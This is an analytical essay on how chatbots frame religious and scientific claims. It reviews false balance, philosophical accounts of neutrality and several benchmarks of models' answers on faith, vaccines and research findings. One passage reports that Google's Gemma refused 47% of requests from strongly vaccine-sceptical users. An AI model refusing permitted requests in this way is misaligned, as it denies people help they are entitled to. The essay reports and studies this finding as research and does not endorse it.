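*The Polite Liar* (2025) offers another reason to frame claims individually. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 60% confidence are correct 60% of the time. Its users can still be misled, because they see only the wording, not the percentage. Good calibration does not help the reader if the model states an uncertain claim about the origin of life as flatly as the age of the Earth.

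The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to classify each claim. A young-earth creationist may say that the Earth's age is partly a metaphysical question, because geologists dated the rocks on the assumption that no miracles had occurred. This argument is too broad, because a miracle that left no trace could undermine any claim about the past, including that the Romans crucified Jesus. Other cases, such as a reported healing at a shrine, are harder to classify.

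An unbiased chatbot that framed each claim separately would still attribute religious claims more often than scientific ones, because many central religious claims are metaphysical, while most of what people ask about science is well established.

### Three test claims

Gould, Plantinga and Rawls did not write these works about chatbots, so the table shows where their arguments seem to lead.

| Approach | The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old | Jesus rose from the dead | Cruelty is wrong |
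|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding false balance | Assert | Attribute | Unclear, since no experiment could settle it |
| Plantinga on basic beliefs | Assert | Attribute, without calling believers irrational | Assert, even without supporting evidence |
| Gould's separate domains | Assert | Unclear, since it is a religious claim about a physical event | Leave to religion and moral debate |
| Rawls's public reason | Assert | Attribute | Assert where basic rights are at stake |
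| Claim by claim | Assert | Assert the history and attribute the miracle | Assert |

Every approach, including those most sympathetic to religion, supports stating the age of the Earth as fact. Plantinga accepts that new information can undermine a basic belief. For example, someone who sees a rose-coloured wall is no longer justified in believing it is that colour once they know that they are wearing rose-coloured glasses. Radiometric dating could undermine a belief in a young Earth in the same way. Rawls's public reason relies on evidence and facts "open to public view", and the geological evidence fits that description well.

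The resurrection is the hardest claim to fit into Gould's view of science and religion. The Carnegie Council quotes a rule from his later book *Rocks of Ages* against claiming that God directly ordains important events in nature's history through interference that can be known only through revelation. A bodily resurrection seems to break this rule. If it does, Christians can accept Gould's way of reconciling science and religion only if they take the central claim of Christianity symbolically.

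A chatbot can do better by framing each claim separately. It can state as fact that the Romans crucified Jesus and that some of his followers soon said they had seen him alive. Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, written in the 50s CE, lists such appearances. The chatbot would then say that Christians believe God raised Jesus from the dead.

A chatbot should attribute the claim that the resurrection did not happen, as well as the claim that it did, even though there is strong evidence that dead people stay dead. The philosopher David Hume argued in 1748 that testimony for a miracle can hardly ever outweigh the evidence for the law of nature that it breaks. But Christians agree that dead people do not naturally revive, and claim that God made an exception. How likely that is depends on whether there is a God.

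A chatbot can't justify saying that cruelty is wrong, or that slavery was, by pointing to an experiment. Widespread agreement isn't enough either, because slavery was wrong even in the many past societies where most people with any power accepted it.

Plantinga's argument is strongest here. Most people do not infer that cruelty is wrong from anything more certain. If a chatbot may assert it anyway, then a lack of supporting evidence can't be the only reason to say "believers hold that God exists" instead of "God exists". The main remaining reason is that thoughtful people of almost every religion and none condemn cruelty but disagree about God. This is a good reason to frame the two claims differently, but it has little to do with science.

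Gould's and Rawls's theories both give incomplete answers. Gould assigns morality to religion, although many atheists have well-developed moral views. Rawls's political values clearly rule out slavery, which violates equal basic liberties, but it is less clear whether they rule out tormenting a cat. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls wrote that cruelty to animals is certainly wrong, but he placed the subject outside his theory.

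### Neutrality as users perceive it

Developers who can't settle these arguments may prefer to ask users whether an answer seems neutral. Philosophers distinguish neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) explains that Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible. For example, reading "Christians believe" many times might weaken someone's faith even if that wasn't the aim. The philosopher Joseph Raz added that neutrality can be a matter of degree, which suggests that researchers might be able to measure it.

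Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied how Americans perceive the political slant of AI models. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes how they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) quotes their abstract, which reports 180,126 assessments from 10,007 Americans who compared answers in pairs. On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Both Democrats and Republicans saw this slant, though Republicans thought it was stronger. Respondents thought OpenAI's models leaned furthest left, followed by those from xAI, which advertises its lack of bias.

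The researchers then told the models to take a neutral stance. On the death penalty, a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and said there was no widespread consensus. Respondents found such answers less biased and of higher quality, and trusted them more.

The same instruction could do harm on a question of fact. An answer about the age of the Earth that gave both sides and said that opinions differ might well seem more neutral to a mixed audience. Harrison reports that Hall, a political economist at Stanford, cautions that the answers users see as neutral may not be the factually correct ones. Hall thinks some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh perceptions of slant.

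Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose a more precise standard. They ask people on each side of an issue whether they approve of an answer, and turn the ratings into a score from 0 to 1 for each side. They first discard any answer that another answer beats with one side without doing worse with the other. From the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest gap:

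minimise |s₁ − s₂|

In a study of 7,434 Americans and 20 political issues, an answer with one paragraph for each side won on 60% of the issues. Its average approval score was 0.68 from the more conservative side and 0.69 from the more liberal side. Some participants objected to presenting both sides at all, including an opponent of school vouchers who complained that "There are not two sides of this coin".

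If a developer applied this standard to the age of the Earth, it could favor a misleading answer. In an invented example, a plain answer of 4.5 billion years scores 0.3 with young-earth creationists and 0.8 with everyone else. An answer of 6,000 years scores 0.8 and 0.2, and one that treats the question as open scores 0.6 and 0.6. No answer scores higher than another with both groups, so all three remain eligible. The developer would then choose the answer that treats the question as open, because both groups score it equally.

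Stray and colleagues avoid this result by testing only questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions. They accept that approval is not the same as truth, but they expect people to object to misleading arguments, which would make the winning answers more accurate. They have not yet tested this on factual disputes.

They also suggest a way to decide which positions an answer should include. If it has room for k positions, any sufficiently like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population gets one. With three positions, the threshold is a third of the population, so the 37% of Americans who chose the creationist answer in Gallup's poll might qualify, while American Jews, Muslims and Buddhists would be far too few. Because the rule depends on group size, not evidence, it suits disputes about values much better than disputes about facts.

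Users' perceptions still matter, because people may not listen to a chatbot they consider biased. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found this effect for political bias, and a creationist who thinks a chatbot is hostile to religion may likewise dismiss its correct answer about the Earth's age. Hall and his co-authors plan to test answers on questions where the facts are clear, and he suspects that a just-the-facts tone could itself seem biased. If it does, a developer could change the tone without changing the age given, for instance by mentioning that many Christians accept an old Earth.

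## How models answer where religious and scientific claims meet

### The age of the universe

When asked "How old is the universe?", OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered about 13.8 billion years. It also gave a more precise figure of 13.797 billion years, listed the measurements behind it and explained that the count starts at the Big Bang, but did not mention religion. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) includes this answer as an example of omissive bias. The researchers asked Americans whether they would expect answers to various questions to refer to religion. This question scored 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-5.4's answer scored 0. They report similar patterns in the other 26 models they tested.

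Wingate and colleagues think the model left out a relevant perspective. They argue that the question is also a religious one for many people, and that the answer could have mentioned creation stories, young-earth and old-earth creationism, or the long dialogue between cosmology and religious belief. They don't consider the answer hostile to religion.

But the model answered a factual question correctly, and the survey is weak evidence that it should have said more. The instructions introduced the questions as "ethical, moral or religious" ones that might come up between two ordinary people, so participants probably took a question about the age of the universe as a religious one. They were also predicting what an answer would contain, not saying whether they wanted a chatbot to mention religion. Only about 33 people rated each question, so the true figure could easily be 0.5 or 0.8. The paper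 also doesn't explain how it converted a five-point scale, with "maybe" in the middle, into a score between 0 and 1.

It is odd that the benchmark includes this question. The researchers used a model to pick questions from real conversations and told it to discard any that were mainly factual or scientific. Either the model failed to discard this one, or it came from the universities and religious groups that contributed extra questions.

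Because the benchmark counts any mention of religion, it would also give equal credit to an answer that notes that many religious people accept this age and one that presents a young universe as a viable alternative.

Any fault in the answer is arguably in the science. GPT-5.4 said the universe is 13.797 billion years old, a figure the Planck satellite team published in 2018. It left out the team's margin of error, about 23 million years, and didn't mention that the calculation assumes the standard model of cosmology is right.

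### Evolution and creation

No published study seems to have counted how often chatbots state evolution as fact when asked about creationism in ordinary conversation. The nearest evidence comes from Guan, who asked five models to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely six scientific and six religious claims were to be true. The scientific claims included human evolution and the Big Bang, and the religious claims included that God created the universe, that God answers prayer and that heaven exists.

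| Model | Scientific claims (average) | Religious claims (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83 | 36 |
| GPT-5 | 83 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82 | 45 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89 | 27 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84 | 29 |

A rating requires a position that a model could avoid in conversation by writing "Christians believe". These models rated the religious claims as much less likely than the scientific ones, but not as refuted. Guan did not test whether the ratings match the models' answers in open conversation.

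The scientific list is also uneven. One item says that most cells in the human body are bacterial, but current estimates put the numbers of human and bacterial cells fairly close. Guan reports only averages, so evolution may have scored well above them.

Some models' ratings of religious claims depended on who endorsed them. The models first read the river-forecasting records of Guan's two fictional villagers. DeepSeek-V3 then rated religious claims 31.5 points higher when the better forecaster endorsed them than when the other man did, although skill at predicting floods is little evidence for a religious claim. The gap was 10.7 points for GPT-5 and under 5 in either direction for the other three models. Guan collected only one response per prompt, so these numbers are rough.

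*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* found no false balance when users voiced doubts about science. It focused on climate change, then used vaccines and evolution to check whether the results carried over. This comes closer to a conversation with a creationist, although a user who doubts evolution may not be religious.

### When the user states a belief

A researcher could test whether models give believers different facts by posing as a Baptist, a Hindu and an atheist and asking each time how humans came to exist. Nobody appears to have published such a test. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) uses part of this design, comparing the facts that models give to randomly selected personas. But it measures only whether the answers agree, so a model that told every persona the Earth was 6,000 years old would score very well.

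The evidence on vaccines is better. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), simulated users ranged from strongly sceptical of vaccine safety to strongly accepting of the evidence, and some stated no view. A model judge scored 5,400 answers from six systems on a scale from 0 (anti-vaccine) to 10 (vaccines are safe and effective). GPT, DeepSeek, Mistral and Claude scored close to 10 whatever view the user stated, though Claude averaged 8.4 when the user stated none.

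Google's Gemma also scored close to 10 with most users, but its answers to vaccine sceptics averaged only about 8. It refused 47% of requests from strongly sceptical users, compared with at most 5% from anyone else. These users stated an attitude to vaccines but not a religion, so the result may not apply to people who object to vaccines on religious grounds.

*Calibrated?* (2026) tested how the patient's religion, rather than the user's, affects models' answers. The researchers took 2,364 questions from the US medical licensing exam and added a sentence saying that the patient was Catholic, Muslim or atheist, or one about the patient's sexual orientation. They report that such details distort models' accuracy and confidence. A patient's religion would not affect the right answer to most of these questions, so ideally adding it would have changed neither.

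### Spirits, prayer and medicine

Guan's village also provides some evidence on supernatural explanations of illness, such as spirits from a burial ground sending a summer fever, or spirits protecting a family's cattle during an outbreak. When Guan told the models that they had lived in the village all their lives and that everyone there knew the spirits existed, their average ratings for such explanations rose from 7 or less out of 100 to between 26 and 63. Llama's rose from 0.3 to 62.8. This resembles an answer within a framework, but the models may have been playing a believer rather than reasoning about a world with spirits.

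Some models' ratings changed in response to much less. When a villager merely said that a river spirit helped him make his forecasts, DeepSeek-V3's average rating for the other spirit explanations rose from 7.0 to 29.8 and Llama's from 0.3 to 21.2, while Qwen's stayed near zero.

Claims about God and the afterlife scored far higher than claims about village spirits, but this is weak evidence that models favour the supernatural claims of large religions, because the claims weren't comparable. One claim about God was that divine intervention *sometimes* causes events, which a single case would make true, while each claim about spirits gave a specific cause for a specific event. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* found that models treat religions differently when advising a user who is thinking of converting, but whether they treat comparable factual claims from different religions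 alike remains largely untested.

There also appears to be no audit of what chatbots say about healing through prayer, and little on traditional medicine. The closest study, published in *BMJ Open*, tested five chatbots in February 2025 on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that half of the answers were inaccurate and incomplete. According to the Miami Herald, the scoring was deliberately strict and many questions were designed to draw out bad answers, such as one asking for alternative therapies better than chemotherapy. The error rate for ordinary questions would probably be lower, and newer models may do better.

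An audit of traditional medicine would have to judge each claim separately. Artemisinin, a standard malaria drug, comes from a plant that Chinese physicians recommended for fevers centuries ago. But the drug's success doesn't show that the body contains the energy channels the same tradition describes.

### Jesus, the Bible and God

The most detailed published AI answers on Christianity come from the *AI Christian Benchmark* by The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical organisation. The benchmark put seven common Google searches, such as "Does God exist?" and "Was Jesus a real person?", to the free versions of seven AI platforms. Seven Christian scholars graded the answers. A score of 65 out of 100 meant that an answer broadly reflected the Nicene Creed, a fourth-century statement of Christian belief. The scores therefore measure orthodoxy rather than accuracy, but the quoted answers still show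 how the models respond.

When asked whether Jesus was real, a Meta model listed in the benchmark as Llama 3.7 began most of its answers by calling his historicity "a topic of ongoing debate among scholars and historians". This is misleading, because nearly all historians accept that he lived. The model may have hedged because the question was about a religious figure. One GPT-4o answer to "Who is Jesus?" was better, stating that historians generally agree on his existence and crucifixion.

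A DeepSeek model answered that many scholars consider the resurrection highly probable "regardless of their personal interpretation". Llama answered that there is limited empirical evidence either way and that belief depends largely on faith. The Gospel Coalition preferred DeepSeek's answer, but Llama's is more accurate. Scholars who think the resurrection highly probable are mostly Christians, so their personal beliefs matter a great deal.

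Llama did worst on the existence of God. In most of its answers, it called the question "deeply personal and philosophical", said people have many perspectives and asked what the user thought. It avoided taking sides, but a reader would have learned almost nothing about the arguments.

"What is the gospel?" had an average score of 66, while no other question averaged above 57. The Gospel Coalition suggests that this is because there is a lot of good text about the gospel online. A simpler explanation is that the question is about what Christianity teaches, not whether it is true.

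Overall scores in the executive summary of *AI Christian Benchmark* (Graham, 2025) range from 40 for Llama to 64 for DeepSeek and Perplexity. The DeepSeek model tested had only 8 billion parameters, and larger DeepSeek models might score differently. Graham counts two platforms that guided readers toward Christianity, three that guided them away and two that gave all sides. A later presentation, also titled *AI Christian Benchmark* (G20 Interfaith Forum, 2026), counts two that guided readers toward Christianity, two that guided them away and three that gave all sides. Apparently one platform was reclassified from guiding readers away to giving all sides, so these categories depend heavily on judgment.

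Surveys designed for people are a poor way to find out how a model would discuss God. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) uses one with four possible answers, which state whether the respondent believes and whether they have changed their mind. There is no agnostic option, and every answer assumes a personal history. A model that picks one has to state plainly what it believes, which it might never do in conversation.

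### Overstated research findings

Stating science as fact is harder to defend if models also state weak or narrow findings that way. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 research summaries written by ten models. They classed a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without saying how many members it applied to, used the present tense for a study's results, or recommended action. For example, one abstract reported that an operation for blocked leg arteries "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients with no other surgical options. DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option" for such patients.

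The table gives the share of texts with a generalised conclusion, for 100 medical abstracts and the newer models' summaries of them.

| Text | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | n/a |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

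Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. This result was borderline for Claude 3.7, which generalised only one percentage point less often than ChatGPT-4.5, whose summaries did differ significantly.

The researchers also compared several models with experts who summarise medical articles for other doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. But the study compared each summary only with its source, so it counted a generalisation as an error even if other research supported it. For example, "Statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" is a fair statement of the evidence as a whole, although a single trial may report only that they did so in its own patients.

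In a follow-up study, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked people and two models how best to report a statistically significant result of medium size. Of the people, 64% chose the attributed wording, "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose the plain assertion, "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the plain assertion 52% of the time, on the grounds that it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek-V3.1 was closer to the human respondents, choosing the attributed wording 56% of the time.

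Peters and colleagues also asked 432 people and the two models to rate 18 research conclusions on five-point scales. ChatGPT-5 rated the conclusions about one point more credible than laypeople did, while psychologists and biomedical researchers rated them slightly less credible than laypeople did. Across all groups, wordings with "might" or "the study suggests" scored 0.14 points lower on credibility than plain assertions. Adding "Christians believe" to a religious claim might lower its credibility by a similarly small amount, but the study covered only psychology and medicine.

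Models may also pick up overstatement from research papers. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used an OpenAI model to rate how strongly different parts of a paper state its main result. Outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts tended to make stronger claims than discussion sections. A chatbot that can read only the abstract would therefore miss some of the caution in the discussion.

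Models also tend to agree too readily that research supports a claim. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes a test in which ChatGPT judged 719 hypotheses from business journals. In 2025 it was right 80% of the time but identified only 16.4% of the false hypotheses. Most of the hypotheses must therefore have been true, and a program that always answered "true" would have scored at most about five points lower than ChatGPT. The test used a small, free model and hypotheses from one field.

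Users who try to check such claims may find that many of the papers a model cites are not valid evidence. In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026), models judged 17 hypotheses about medical causes and cited papers as evidence. They judged 9 to 14 of the hypotheses correctly, but the proportion of valid citations ranged from 11% for the weakest model to 58% for Gemini Pro.

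## When models leave religion out

A chatbot that tells a grieving user to talk to friends or a therapist, without mentioning clergy or prayer, has said nothing false, but its answer may be incomplete. The AllFaith Religious Representation Benchmark, which Wingate and colleagues released in May 2026, is the main attempt to measure such omissions. It tests whether models mention religion at all when they answer everyday ethical questions. Most of the questions concern matters such as grief, guilt, marriage and the meaning of life, and the one about the age of the universe is among the unusual ones.

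The benchmark comes from the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI. Deseret News' *Studies find religious bias in AI models* (2026) lists its four member universities as Baylor (Baptist), Brigham Young (Latter-day Saint), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish). Brigham Young says it leads the group, and Sinai and Synapses reports that the idea came from the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Gerrit Gong, an apostle of that church, announced the consortium in Rome in October 2025. The consortium presented its first three studies in Athens in May 2026. One was the benchmark, and the other two covered religious conversion and how rarely research on AI bias considers religion.

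The consortium CEFE-AI (2026), in slides for an interfaith forum, names as its funders the Simmons Research Endowment and the BH Roberts Foundation, which contributed in kind. It also says that it isn't trying to win converts, silence critics or embarrass AI companies. But its members share an interest in having AI models mention religion more often, and none of them is a Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist or secular university. This affected which questions they asked, but it doesn't make their measurements wrong.

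### Choosing the questions

Most of the questions come from WildChat. Software extracted about 1.2 million possible questions from roughly 838,000 conversations. A Qwen model cut these to about 4,500, GPT-5 cut them to about 1,100, and the researchers picked 205 by hand. They added 138 questions from religious contributors: 60 from Latter-day Saint materials, 28 from Data Nation (a non-profit of Jewish technologists), 26 from Notre Dame and 24 from Baylor.

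The Wild Hunt's *Study Finds AI Often Omits Religious Perspectives in Ethical Questions* (2026) explains that the researchers selected questions to which faith traditions might plausibly contribute. The two models had stricter instructions, which were to reject any question that used religious words and to keep a question only if a strong answer would probably be incomplete without religion or spirituality. The benchmark therefore assumes that religion belongs in the answers. A low score shows that a model tends to leave religion out, but doesn't establish that this is a mistake.

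GPT-5 was also one of the models the researchers later tested. It could evidently identify questions where religion might be relevant when told to look for them. This suggests that models leave religion out because of how they usually answer, not because they lack knowledge of it.

The researchers kept 150 of the 343 questions for the benchmark. Of these, 109 came from WildChat, 26 from Latter-day Saint materials, and 15 from Jewish, Protestant and Catholic contributors combined. Latter-day Saints are about 2% of Americans, but their materials supplied 17% of the questions.

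### Scoring the answers

The researchers put each question once to each of 27 models, for a total of 4,050 answers. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how much religion it contained. A brief mention in a list of options earned 1, and a predominantly religious answer earned 4. The researchers then counted any score above 0 as a full success, so a model could pass by naming a religion, a practice such as prayer or a leader such as an imam.

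The bar for the top mark is very low. One of the consortium's slides shows a long answer about what makes life enjoyable, most of it about relationships, absorbing work and good food. It received the top mark because it mentioned Buddhism in a passing remark about contentment. Another slide shows an answer to a user who was having an affair with a co-worker and asked whether to stop. That answer received the lowest mark, although it warned that affairs devastate families emotionally. The benchmark gives no credit for moral advice in secular terms. Deseret News obscures this when it describes the results as showing how often models bring up "religious or ethical ideas".

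In another of the researchers' examples, a user who thought they had made many mistakes over the past year asked what to do. GPT-5.4 advised the user to write the mistakes down and sort them into those they could fix, those that called for an apology and those they could not change. It described a good apology and suggested drawing up a few personal rules for the next year. It added that if the mistakes involved serious harm or overwhelming shame, the user might talk to "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor".

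Wingate and colleagues present this answer as having no religious content, although it lists a spiritual advisor among its options. They object that it ignores confession, repentance and absolution, which religions developed for just this situation. That criticism of the advice is reasonable, but the spiritual advisor seems to be exactly the kind of brief mention that should have earned a score of 1. The average score on this question was 0.04, so only one of the 27 models received credit. If the judge often overlooked such mentions, the benchmark makes models look more secular than they are. The researchers leave testing the judge's reliability to future work.

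### What the models did

The models scored 0.084 on average, which means they mentioned religion in about 340 of the 4,050 answers. Most models scored close to 0.1. Grok 4.20 mentioned religion much more often, but still in fewer than 30% of its answers, according to Vigliarolo's *AIs don't like religion* (2026). Vigliarolo adds that only 2% of all answers contained what the consortium considers a meaningful reference to religion.

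Nobody knows why Grok differs. Wingate and colleagues suggest that it learned from posts on X, where people often argue about religion. In his interview with Sinai and Synapses, Wingate thought later training was a more likely cause, because AI companies pretrain on much of the same text. Other companies might have suppressed religion during that later training, but he said there was no evidence of this and that Grok's lead could be chance. Chinese and open-weight models behaved slightly more like Grok. Wingate also wondered whether models treat religion as theoretical and so leave it out when a user wants practical advice.

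The consortium also published results by theme. In the table, the row on existential questions comes from Deseret News, and the other figures come from Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith*.

| Theme | People expected religion | Models mentioned religion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% | 43 points |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% | 45 points |
| Existential and metaphysical questions | 53% | 3% | 50 points |
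| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% | 40 points |

These figures may not match the paper exactly, because the results that the consortium announced covered only 14 of the 27 models.

Wingate and colleagues make two opposite claims about grief. In the results, they report that models scored higher on grief and happiness than on ethics or the meaning of life. In the discussion, they report that models scored lowest on grief, happiness and romantic love, and highest on death, truth and moral theory. The first claim describes the 150 benchmark questions and agrees with the table. The second uses different category names and probably describes the full pool of 343 questions, although the researchers cite charts of the benchmark beside it.

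Both claims could be true. If models readily mention religion when someone asks what happens after death, their answers would mostly match what people expect, and the researchers would have dropped such questions from the final 150. Only the second claim spread. Brown (2026), in *Is AI really neutral about religion?*, reports that the gap is especially visible in practical situations such as grief and marriage, but in the published figures it is widest for existential questions.

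### The typical gap

The researchers chose the final 150 questions because these had the greatest mismatch between people's expectations and models' answers. This makes sense for a benchmark, since developers learn little from a test that models already pass. But it means the headline figures overstate the gap on a typical question, even in the original pool, where religion was supposed to matter to every question.

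How much the results overstate how often models leave religion out depends on the 193 questions that the researchers excluded. For example, if models mentioned religion in 30% of their answers to those questions, the average for the whole pool would be about 21% instead of 8%. The selection also exaggerates people's expectations. With only about 33 raters each, some questions got high ratings by luck, and those were more likely to make the final list. A new survey on the same 150 questions would probably find somewhat lower expectations.

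In the full pool, which gives a fairer picture, people's ratings averaged about 3 ("maybe") on a scale from 1 to 5 and differed little between categories. Models usually left religion out here too, but they brought it up on some questions where people also expected it.

Across the 343 questions, the correlation between people's expectations and models' mentions of religion was 0.257, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that mentions rose exactly in line with expectations. People's ratings account for only about 7% of the variation in the models' scores. Wingate and colleagues call the two "largely uncorrelated", which is a slight overstatement because a correlation of that size across 343 questions is very unlikely to be chance. The ratings are also noisy and mostly close to "maybe", so a high correlation would be hard for any model to achieve.

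Even so, the correlation is better evidence than the gap, because it doesn't depend on the questions with the greatest mismatch or require the two scales to mean the same thing. It suggests that models are poor at identifying which questions people associate with religion, regardless of how much religion their answers should include overall.

### What the survey measured

The polling firm Verasight recruited 1,125 Americans for the survey. Each person rated ten questions on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders if the question came up between "two ordinary people". The scale ran from "definitely not" to "definitely yes".

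Two ordinary people often know each other. A friend who hears about a death in the family may know that the family goes to church, and would mention the priest for that reason. Wingate compares the benchmark to a library visitor asking for help with grief from a librarian who knows nothing about them. The survey question was about a situation closer to the friend's, and people might well expect less religion from the librarian.

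People can also expect religion to come up without wanting it to. An atheist with devout relatives may expect to hear about God after a bereavement and dread it. More religious participants gave higher ratings, but even non-religious participants gave moderate ones, which Wingate and colleagues take as a sign that people of all kinds can see religion's relevance. It could equally be a sign that non-religious Americans know many of the people around them are religious.

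Public accounts of the survey often miss this distinction. Religion News Service's *AI has a bias toward Catholicism, researchers say* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying models avoided religion "even in cases where many users indicated they might find them appropriate". The survey did not ask chatbot users what they would find appropriate.

Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) announced that most people expect religious perspectives in answers to ethical questions. The researchers converted the ratings into yes or no without explaining how, and whether the claim is true depends on how they counted "maybe". In a hypothetical example, 33 people rate a question. Six choose each of the definite yes, probable yes, probable no and definite no answers, and nine choose "maybe", so the average is exactly 3. A majority of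 21 people would then expect religious perspectives if "maybe" counts as yes, but only 12 would if it counts as no.

| What counts as expecting religion | Share of the 33 people |
|---|---|
| "Probably yes" and "definitely yes" | 36% |
| Those two and "maybe" | 64% |
| Everything except "definitely not" | 82% |

The last row uses the researchers' rule for models, which counted anything above the lowest score. Published shares of 45% to 59%, with average ratings around 3, fit the middle row best. The researchers also describe a question with an average rating of 3 or more as one where people expected religious content, which supports the same row. If so, the announcement counted many people who answered "maybe" as expecting religious content.

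Comparing 59% with 16% has a further problem, because the first figure is a share of people who hold an opinion and the second is how often models mention religion. If 59% of people expect religion in an answer about grief, it doesn't follow that a model should mention it 59% of the time. Perhaps it should do so every time, because most people expect it, or only when the user gives some sign of being religious. Nobody appears to have had ordinary people answer the 150 questions and counted how many answers mention religion, which would allow a direct comparison.

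The survey also covers only Americans, who are more religious than people in most other rich countries. The WildChat questions came from users around the world, and the researchers translated some of them into English. So 33 Americans could have rated a question from someone in Japan or Brazil.

### Absence as a harm

Most research on bias looks for something present in a model's answers, such as a slur or a stereotype, rather than for what the answers leave out. Gina Christian quotes Wingate and colleagues on this contrast in *AI models overlook religion, but also favor some faiths*. The idea that leaving a group out can harm it predates these models. In 1976, the communication researchers George Gerbner and Larry Gross argued that viewers learn from television who matters in society, and that a group's absence from it amounts to "symbolic annihilation". Two years later, the sociologist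 Gaye Tuchman applied the phrase to women, whom American television showed far less often than men.

In 2017, the algorithmic fairness researchers Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues took up a similar idea, distinguishing two kinds of harm. An allocative harm denies somebody a resource, as when software wrongly rejects a loan application. A representational harm affects how people see a group, even if no individual loses anything measurable. Consistent omission can cause representational harm. One answer about grief that leaves out religion matters very little, but if nearly all chatbots leave it out of nearly all such answers, users might come to think that religion has nothing to offer the bereaved. The benchmark did not test this prediction about long-term effects.

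Every answer omits something. GPT-5.4's advice about past mistakes also left out Stoic philosophy, exercise, poetry and the law. Wingate concedes in his interview that Portugal, Coca-Cola and the cryptocurrency industry probably all want AI companies to represent them better. To call an omission a bias, a critic therefore needs a baseline for how often the thing should appear. Tuchman could compare women's presence on television with their share of the population, which is about half. In a 2023 study of "geographical erasure", Schwöbel and colleagues compared how often language models name a country with its share of the world's English speakers.

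Religion has no such simple baseline. Most people worldwide identify with a religion, but that doesn't show how many of them want religious advice on a given personal problem. The survey was meant to provide a better baseline, but it falls short mainly because it measured expectations about a different kind of conversation.

Wingate's most persuasive point does not depend on a survey. He told Deseret News that models encourage people to talk to family, friends, teachers or a therapist, but not to clergy of any religion. Many people turn to clergy, and always omitting them is harder to defend when an answer lists other people who could help than when it has no room for a list. The benchmark counts only religious helpers. Researchers could test Wingate's claim by counting how often models suggest each kind of helper and comparing the results with where people go for help.

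### Offering religion without assuming belief

Wingate and colleagues propose that models mention religious resources as one option where relevant, ask whether the user would like a religious perspective, or suggest clergy, scripture, prayer or a religious community. They don't want religion in every answer, and they say their results are not evidence of hostility to it. Wingate told Sinai and Synapses that he had expected the models' answers to include at least a closing sentence offering to explore religious views.

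He also argues that chatbots can make lonely people lonelier and that a congregation might help them, whether or not its religion is true. OpenAI's researchers take a similar view of ChatGPT. Christianity Daily's *Islam Accounts for 45% of ChatGPT’s Religion-Related Requests, Christianity 34%* quotes them as saying that spiritual guidance belongs to "individuals, religious leaders, and congregations". On that view, it is better for a model to tell a grieving churchgoer to call the minister than to offer its own thoughts on heaven. The same argument supports suggesting a choir or a bereavement group, so it justifies including religious communities among the suggestions but not favoring them.

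Vigliarolo objects that people who don't ask about faith shouldn't get answers based on it. Models already give a Christian, Hindu or Muslim perspective when a user requests one, so anyone who wants religious advice can get it. This is a good argument against religious answers to neutral questions, but a weaker one against a brief offer of a religious perspective, which the user can ignore. The argument also assumes that users know to ask.

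Axios notes that adding religion could feel like proselytising, while never mentioning it can make secularism the default. Even a brief suggestion such as "You could talk to your pastor" implies that the user is Christian, and might distress someone who left a church after being abused there. A model can reduce these risks by naming no particular religion and not repeating an offer the user has declined. Christopher Helland, a sociologist of religion whom Brown interviewed, doubts that any choice is neutral.

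Users disagree about what they want from AI on religion. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that some people use chatbots to interpret religious texts and explore their beliefs, often because they have no human guide. Others questioned whether AI should influence religious beliefs at all, and one warned that language models can't be trusted on what Islam permits and forbids. Wingate doesn't ask AI for advice about his own life, though he acknowledges that his family and religious community make this easy for him.

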